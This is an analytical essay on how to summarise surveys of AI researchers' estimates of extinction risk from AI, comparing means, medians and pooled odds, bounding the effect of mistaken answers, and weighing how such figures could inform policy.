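Both 3.6% and 16.2% can be accurate summaries of the same answers. Leaving out the 15% of respondents with the highest answers roughly halves the mean but does not change the median. The geometric mean of odds also falls by close to half, but how zeros are treated affects it even more.

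Trimming 10% of answers from each end removes only part of this tail, which contains more than 10% of the answers. It still lowers the mean from 16.2% to 11.5%, because the highest tenth of answers average 70%, much further from the mean than the lowest tenth, which are all within a fraction of a point of zero.

### How many points of the mean come from the high tail?

According to AI Impacts, 9% of respondents in 2022 gave the worst of the five outcomes a probability of 50% or more. The mean for that outcome was 14%. Even if everyone in that 9% had answered exactly 50%, their answers would have accounted for 4.5 of the 14 points, or about a third. If they averaged 65%, their answers accounted for 5.9 points, and everyone else averaged 9%.

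High answers raise the mean more on the general extinction question. If 15% of the 2023 respondents answered 50% or more, they contributed at least 7.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean, and almost 10 if their answers averaged 65%. In 2024, the most worried quarter of respondents gave answers averaging between 36% and 60%, according to the earlier estimate from the quartiles Hanania gives. They therefore contributed between 9 and 15 points of the 18.2% pooled mean.

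When a newspaper reports that "AI researchers put the risk at 18% on average", that figure therefore comes mostly from the highest quarter of answers. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is only as reliable as those answers. A survey team that wanted to check the mean would learn most by checking them first.

### Why did the mean fall between 2022 and 2023?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability given to the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A small group could have caused the whole drop. If 43 of the 559 respondents in 2022 had answered 5% instead of 70%, the mean would have been 9%, the median still 5%, and the share answering 10% or more would have been 40% instead of 48%. The actual share in 2023 was 38%.

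The share of respondents who answered 50% or more probably shrank. With a mean of 9%, that share could have stayed at 9% only if nearly everyone had given the lowest number the published shares allow, including exactly 50% for everyone in that group. By the rougher estimate above, the share fell to 2% or 3%, which would account for about 4.5 points of the 5-point fall in the mean.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Even if answers varied as much as on the general question, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the fall would be almost five times its standard error. Data cleaning can't explain it either, since Grace and colleagues removed no answers to this question in 2023, and the survey software did not accept invalid ones.

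According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 survey went to authors at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. If authors at the new venues worried less, the mean would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

But about 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences. If this group still averaged 14%, everyone else would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. Grace and colleagues say that the original group had very similar opinions to the full sample, which seems to rule out a gap of that size. Their supporting table, however, only compares forecasts of when AI will be able to do things such as fold laundry or write a bestseller, and people who agree about those dates can still disagree about extinction.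 Calculating the 2023 mean for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone would settle this, if the open data record where each person published.

Dropout may also explain part of the fall in the mean. Only 73% of participants finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered the question about the five outcomes. If the people who left early were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 mean was too high. But even if all 179 people who didn't answer had said 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, so at least 1.6 points of the fall must have another cause.

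AI Impacts also changed how it paid people. In 2022 it usually offered money, experimenting with payment before settling on $50 in the last round. In 2023 it offered everyone in the main survey $50. If the more reliable payment drew in people with little interest in the subject, very high estimates may have become rarer.

Researchers may also have changed their minds. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and a year of public argument about AI risk, and the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The mean probability of an "extremely good" outcome, 24% in 2022, fell slightly, as did that of an extremely bad one, which suggests that researchers had not simply become more hopeful. Experience with real products may have made dramatic futures of either kind seem less likely. But a sample with fewer people who hold strong views would produce the same pattern, so the averages can't show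 whether opinions changed or different people answered. Comparing the answers of people who took both surveys could distinguish the two explanations.

### How far off could the averages be?

In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), the econometricians Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out what can still be learned from a sample when an unknown part of it is wrong. Their method requires an upper limit on the share of wrong answers, but users don't have to guess which answers are wrong.

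Let $e$ be the contamination share, meaning the fraction of answers that don't express the respondent's belief about the question asked. Let $m$ be the published mean, $\mu$ the mean of the genuine answers, and $\nu$ the mean of the mistaken ones. Then

$$m = (1-e)\mu + e\nu \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = \frac{m - e\nu}{1-e}$$

Nobody knows $\nu$, but it must be between 0 and 1. The genuine mean is lowest if every mistaken answer was 100% and highest if every one was 0%:

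$$\frac{m-e}{1-e} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{m}{1-e}$$

Mistaken answers affect the median differently, by changing which answer is in the middle. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are mistaken. If all five are at the top, the genuine answers are the lowest 95, and their median is at the 47.5th percentile of the full set. If all five are at the bottom, the genuine median is at the 52.5th percentile. The table applies both calculations to the pooled 2024 answers, using the mean that Portfolio reports.

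| Mistaken answers | Mean of genuine answers | Where their median lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.4% to 18.4% | 49.5th to 50.5th percentile |
| 5% | 13.9% to 19.2% | 47.5th to 52.5th percentile |
| 10% | 9.1% to 20.2% | 45th to 55th percentile |
| 15% | 3.8% to 21.4% | 42.5th to 57.5th percentile |

Mistaken answers can inflate the published mean of 18% much more than they can deflate it, because an answer can be up to 82 points above that mean but only 18 points below it. If 5% of answers are mistaken, the genuine mean could be up to 4.3 points below the published one but at most 1 point above it.

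If 5% of answers were mistaken, the genuine median would lie between the 47.5th and 52.5th percentiles of all answers. That range is narrow in percentiles but wider in probabilities, because respondents favor round numbers. In 2024, 49% of respondents answered less than 10%, and many of them presumably answered 5%, so the 47.5th percentile is probably 5% and the 52.5th is almost certainly 10%. The genuine median could therefore be either of these two numbers, which are the most popular answers. With 15% mistaken answers, it would probably still be between 5% and 10%, while the mean could be almost anything from 4% to 21%.

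These are worst cases. The low end for the mean assumes that every mistaken person answered 100%, and a sample may not contain that many such answers. In the invented version of the 2023 answers, the highest 5% average 82%. Removing them lowers the mean from 16.2% to 12.7%, whereas the formula's low end is 11.8%. If 5% of the 2024 answers were random numbers averaging 50%, the mean of the genuine answers would be 16.5%.

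The ranges describe only the people who answered the intended question. An estimate of the whole sample's average belief also has to include the unknown beliefs of the people who answered mistakenly, which widens the range for 5% mistaken answers to between 13.2% and 23.2%.

Sampling error is small by comparison. With 1,489 answers and a standard deviation of about 23 points, the 95% margin of error for the average is 1.2 points either way. A survey ten times as large would cut this to 0.4 points, but it would not reduce the error from mistaken answers if people gave them at the same rate.

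### How many mistakes would overturn each claim?

We can use the same reasoning to calculate what share of answers would have to be mistaken for a claim to be false. The middle column of this table shows the worst case, in which every mistaken answer was 100%. The last column shows the case in which mistaken people answered at random, typing any number from 0 to 100 on the extinction questions or dividing 100% at random among the five outcomes. For claims about a change between two years, we assume that only the year with the higher mean contains mistakes.

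| Claim | Mistaken answers needed, all at 100% | Mistaken answers needed, random |
|---|---|---|
| Half of researchers gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment (2024) | 2% | 2.5% |
| The mean for extinction or disempowerment was above 10% (2024) | 9% | 20% |
| The mean on the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3% (2023 to 2024) | 2.5% | 6% |
| Most researchers gave at least 5% to the worst outcome (2023) | 16% | 25% |
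| More than a third gave at least 10% to the worst outcome (2023) | 7% | 14% |
| The mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9% (2022 to 2023) | 5.5% | 45% |

The figure for the first claim follows from the 51% who answered at least 10%. If a share $e$ of the sample belongs to that group but didn't answer genuinely, the rest of the group makes up $(0.51-e)/(1-e)$ of the genuine answers, which drops below one half once $e$ exceeds 2%. The doubling of the general median to 10% in 2024 is about equally fragile, for the same reason.

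Mistaken low answers can also overturn claims. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question. If 6% of all answers had been mistakes below 10%, half of the genuine answers would have been at least 10%, and the median would have been on the verge of doubling to 10% a year earlier than it did.

About 3% of answers to the questions about dates were clear misreadings, and about 1% of respondents in carefully recruited public panels are bogus. If error rates on the extinction questions are similar, we can't tell whether half of researchers really see at least a 10% risk. Mistakes could also explain the rise in the mean between 2023 and 2024, but only if nearly all of them were very high and the 2023 survey had none. The claim that most researchers give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance is much safer. For it to be false, roughly one answer in six would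 have to be a mistake, and all of those mistakes would have to be too high.

### A case where the summary changed the conclusion

*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 online essay, estimated the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The same calculation gives 9.65% with an ordinary mean. The essay was an entry in a competition for arguments that would change a foundation's estimates of AI risk, so the choice of summary mattered a good deal.

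The essay used survey answers that gave a probability for each step in a chain like Carlsmith's. For each simulated forecast, the author randomly picked one person's answer for each step and multiplied these probabilities. Of the many simulated forecasts, 33.2% were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%. The author then summarised the forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, which gives the many very low results far more weight than an ordinary mean does.

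The main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it is the wrong average for someone who has to act on the result. Suppose one urn has 1 red ball in 100 and another has 49 in 100, and someone tosses a coin to pick an urn, then draws a ball. Over 200 rounds, each urn comes up about 100 times, so the draws produce about 1 + 49 = 50 red balls. The chance of red is 25%, which is the ordinary mean of 1% and 49%. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%.

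Someone who trusted the 9% could turn down a good bet. Suppose a bet pays $80 if the ball is red and costs $20 if it isn't. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average, but at 9% it seems to lose $11.

The objection is decisive if the 1% and 49% are two ways the world might be, but weaker if they are two experts' opinions about the same urn. In that case, probability theory doesn't require the truth to be halfway between the experts, and there are respectable arguments for combining forecasts using their odds. The essay's author replied that he knew of no principled reason to prefer either average for this purpose, and that his main point was the wide spread of possible risks.

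The essay's own interpretation of that spread makes the objection hard to answer. It treated the simulated forecasts as describing the worlds we might be living in, with about a one-in-three chance that we live in one where the risk is below 1%. Under that interpretation, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the forecasts, 9.65%.

Drawing each step's probability from a different person also dilutes extreme opinions before any averaging begins. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to each of three steps and an optimist gives 10% to each. Their own totals are 72.9% and 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. If each step comes from either person at random, the mean of the eight possible totals is only 12.5%, because most combinations include at least one low number from the optimist. The geometric mean of odds also drops, from 4.9% to 3.2%. If the survey's respondents tended to be pessimistic or optimistic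 about every step, the mean of their own totals would have been higher than 9.65%.

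## Should extreme answers be dropped, down-weighted or kept?

How to treat extreme answers depends on what the summary is for. A description of what AI researchers believe has to include a sincere answer of 90%, whether or not it is right. Someone estimating the risk itself might give that answer less weight if there is reason to think the respondent is a poor judge. Someone deciding what to do may care about it more than any other answer, because ignoring it would do so much harm if it were right. Answers given by mistake should be dropped for all of these purposes, but survey teams usually can't identify them.

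### Describing what researchers believe

The median is the best single number for describing opinion because a few errors can't move it far, but it can hide the views of a large minority. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 0.1% and the other 49 answer 90%, the median is 0.1%, the same as if those 49 had answered 1%. In the first case the mean is 44%, which is no better as a description because nobody in the group believes it. A description therefore needs the spread of answers as well as the median.

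### Which answers can a survey team remove?

A survey team has good reason to remove an answer if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the question or rushed, such as a failed comprehension question or a response within two seconds, but an extreme number isn't enough on its own. An analyst who deletes an answer of 90% because it looks absurd is replacing the respondent's opinion with their own, and another analyst may find different answers absurd. In the invented version of the 2023 answers used earlier, removing everyone who answered 50% or more lowers the mean from 16.2% to 7.9%, while removing everyone who answered exactly 0% raises it to 17.6%.

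The survey team should write its rules before it sees the data and apply them equally to low and high answers. Otherwise it may try several reasonable rules and, in good faith, choose the one that gives the result it expected. The rules should also cover a careless respondent's other answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed the answers of 206 people whose probabilities for AI tasks fell for later dates, but kept those people's answers on extinction. This is defensible because a person can misread a question with three dates and still understand one that asks for a single number.

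Exclusion rules that ignore the size of an answer can still change the results if they remove many people. AI Impacts notes that another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), apparently excluded 20% of completed responses. By comparison, roughly 15% of respondents gave 50% or more on the ESPAI's general question in 2023. If hurried or confused people hold different views from the rest, excluding so many could change the tail considerably.

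Standard rules for finding outliers work badly on these answers. A common one removes any answer that is below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the gap between them. In the invented answers these percentiles are 1% and 20%, so the limits are −27.5% and 48.5%. Nobody can answer below zero, so the rule would never remove a low answer but would remove every answer of 50% or more. Applying it again to the remaining answers would also remove those of 30%, and the mean would fall to 6.5%.

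Applying the same rule to the logarithm of the odds gives limits of about 0.008% and 97%, so whether 90% counts as an outlier depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the analyst would keep every high answer and remove only the zeros.

Trimming only the high end biases the mean downwards even when no answer is mistaken. The table shows the effect on the 100 invented answers.

| Answers removed | Mean |
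|---|---|
| None | 16.2% |
| Highest five | 12.7% |
| Lowest five | 17.1% |
| Five from each end | 13.4% |

Removing five answers from each end still lowers the mean by almost three points, so a trimmed mean is a poor estimate of the average belief when opinion is skewed. Removing answers from only one end can also move a median as finely balanced as the one in 2024.

### Estimating the risk itself

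The case for pooling odds with a geometric mean is strongest when the aim is an accurate estimate, because the pooled result reflects the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely changes the ordinary mean. The result is also the same whether you pool the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two people put a risk at 1% and 50%, and then both see evidence that multiplies their odds by 10. Their new estimates are 9% and 91%, and the ordinary mean is 50%. Averaging the original estimates first and then multiplying the odds of that average by 10 gives 77%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order.

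Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining real forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, and the forecasters had useful evidence to draw on, which may not be true of human extinction.

The best objection to pooling odds is that it makes sense only if people mean their extreme numbers literally. Adamczewski tested this on the ESPAI's forecasts of when AI could do all human work by winsorising them, which means replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones. When he raised everything below about 10% to that level and lowered everything above about 90% to that level, pooling the odds gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He found it surprising that the limits had to be so severe, and he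 advised against using winsorising for a headline figure because the choice of limits is subjective and changes the result so much. The same limits would be even more severe for the extinction questions, where about half of respondents answer below 10%.

The right combined estimate depends on the evidence behind the experts' answers, so no formula can find it from the numbers alone. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines two experts who put the risk of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have seen the same evidence, a sensible combined estimate lies between the two, and pooling their odds gives 17%. If both started at 50% and then found independent evidence, the combined estimate is 4%, because each found a separate reason to lower their estimate. If both had started at 1%, the same answers would combine to 81%.

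AI researchers share much of their evidence, so an estimate within the range of their answers is more reasonable than one outside it. A more exact calculation would require knowing what evidence each respondent used and what probability they started from, but the ESPAI doesn't ask about either.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

Weighting people by their forecasting record would lower the combined estimate a lot, because the superforecasters in the XPT gave much lower probabilities than the AI experts. The argument for giving superforecasters more weight is that they have been right more often about other things.

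In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster's track record is little help here. Predicting elections well does not show that someone can predict whether aliens will land, and they think AI extinction is just as unlike the questions on which forecasters have built their records.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters can have a good record even if they habitually overestimate rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher under one common scoring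 rule, and about a trillion under another.

So many questions are needed partly because the forecasters answer different ones, so luck affects them differently. If they all answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament of rare events could therefore detect the habit, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could. It still wouldn't show that a forecaster who is good at judging rare floods or bank failures is also good at judging extinction.

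Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules can encourage higher estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million does best on average by answering about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But this person should also use 0.5% when making decisions, so it isn't clear that the rule inflates the estimate.

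The XPT experts' short-term accuracy showed no clear relationship with their long-term estimates, so it is hard to justify weighting answers heavily by short-term records. A survey team could still report the answers of people with good records separately and let readers decide how much weight to give them.

### Deciding what to do

The mean has its best case when someone has to act. A decision-maker who thinks each of $n$ respondents is equally likely to be right should expect a loss of

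$$\text{expected loss} = L \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The sum divided by $n$ is the ordinary mean. A sincere minority that gives high answers may be right, and the mean includes that possibility in proportion to its size.

But most of the mean comes from that minority, and the mean would barely change if everyone else became far more sceptical. A decision-maker who relies on it must believe that everyone in that minority, including anyone who misread the question or typed a random number, is as likely to be right as any other respondent.

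Many decisions don't depend on which summary someone uses. A precaution that halves the risk and costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. The summaries of the invented 2023 answers ranged from 3.6% to 16.2%, all above that threshold, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for this century exceeds it. If the precaution cost 4% as much as the catastrophe, the risk would have to exceed 8%, so the mean would justify it but the median of 5% would not.

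A policy decision also depends on how much the policy would change the risk, which the ESPAI's extinction questions don't cover. A 90% answer from someone who thinks nothing would help gives less reason to act than a 10% answer from someone who thinks a particular law would halve the risk. One reader raised a similar problem in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and argued that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to prevent an impact, but an estimate of AI risk has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

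Some decision rules don't require averaging the answers. Lawfare describes a "maximin" approach, in which policymakers who face a meaningful but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe choose the policy with the best worst case. High answers then matter only as a sign that the risk should be taken seriously. But people also disagree about each policy's worst case, since restricting AI might create its own dangers.

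### Should these numbers guide policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI to make policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the physics of collisions. They argue that extinction from AI has no comparable record or reliable model, so any probability given for it is just a guess. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if the guessers share the same biases, and people may become AI researchers partly because they already believe that AI will change the world.

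They also argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number without a clear basis doesn't provide one. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely give researchers' combined estimates. Numbers can also mean very different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

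AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that speeds up a technology is guessing that its harms will be small, and one that regulates it is guessing that they may be large. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts also says the survey disproves the common claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for urgent further analysis, rather than acting on the exact figures.

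That is a good reason to pay attention to the surveys, but it doesn't show that a particular percentage can justify a burdensome restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also not fully even-handed. They discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside why they might underestimate it, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That view about the burden of proof gives no reason to think the true risk is low. Estimates too unreliable to support restrictions can't show that restrictions are unnecessary either.

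In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to the essay, arguing that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. She disclosed at the start that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adding that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk and that it may be unclear whether a policy would help or harm. They recommend measures that are useful whether or not AI turns out to be extremely dangerous, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again prefers resilience to restrictions on what companies can release. It objects, among other things, that such restrictions respond to anticipated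 harms instead of demonstrated ones, a point Downes quotes while disagreeing with the essay. That objection is hardest to defend for extinction, because nobody could respond after it had happened.

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers can be written as three shares that add up to 1: evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance. The probability is then the first share divided by the sum of the first two. He applies this to the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics gave about 0.1% and the concerned group about 25%:

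| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These values are possible, but participants did not give them. They show that two groups could see equally little evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, because one group thinks it has good evidence against catastrophe. Lohn accepts that people may find these shares as hard to judge as probabilities, and that different ways of combining them can give strange results. Even without the arithmetic, the two extra questions would help a policymaker learn whether an expert who answers 25% has strong evidence of danger or very little evidence of any kind.

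### A model for reporting disagreement

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the date forecasts in the 2023 ESPAI is a useful example of how to report a survey in which people disagree this much. He made four changes to the earlier analysis and said how confident he was that each was an improvement:

| Change | His confidence |
|---|---|
| Show the middle half of individual views | Very high |
| Combine the questions about tasks and occupations | Moderate |
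| Use the median instead of the mean | Very low |
| Fit curves that pass through each person's answers exactly | High |

He was most confident that charts should show the spread of expert opinion. Earlier charts included a random selection of individual forecasts and a narrow band around the average. The band showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart, so he showed the middle 50%. By his calculation, the median expert saw a 20% chance that AI could do all human work by 2048, but a quarter of experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

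For the extinction questions, a report on the 2024 results could likewise say that half of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, a quarter at 1% or less, and about a quarter at 25% or more. Readers would learn far more from that one sentence than from a mean of 18%.

Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations because readers were choosing between them. Of the seven academic articles he found that reported either forecast, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. Combining the extinction questions is harder to justify because extinction within 100 years and extinction at any time are different events, while doing every task and doing every occupation are nearly the same achievement. A survey report should choose one version for its headline, preferably the general one, and give the others beside it.

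His reason for using the median applies to forecasts of dates, where the median gives the same result whether an analyst combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The extinction questions ask for one number each, so the median doesn't have this advantage there, and analysts don't need to fit curves.

He also found that, for 2080 and 2100, answers about occupations split into two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Any single summary figure would fall between the groups or reflect only one of them, so readers need to see a chart of all the answers. AI Impacts recommends his open-source code to anyone who wants to analyse the data.

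### What a survey report should publish

- The exact wording of every question, with the number of people who saw it and the number who answered.
- A chart of all the answers, with counts for exactly 0%, 50% and 100%.
- The median, the 25th and 75th percentiles and the mean, separately for each version of a question.
- The rules for removing answers, when the team wrote them, how many low and high answers they removed, and the results without any removals.
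- The range of possible results if 1%, 5% or 10% of the remaining answers are mistaken.
- The value used in place of 0% and 100%, if the report pools odds.
- A sample of the reasons people gave for very low, middling and very high answers.
- The anonymised answers and the code.
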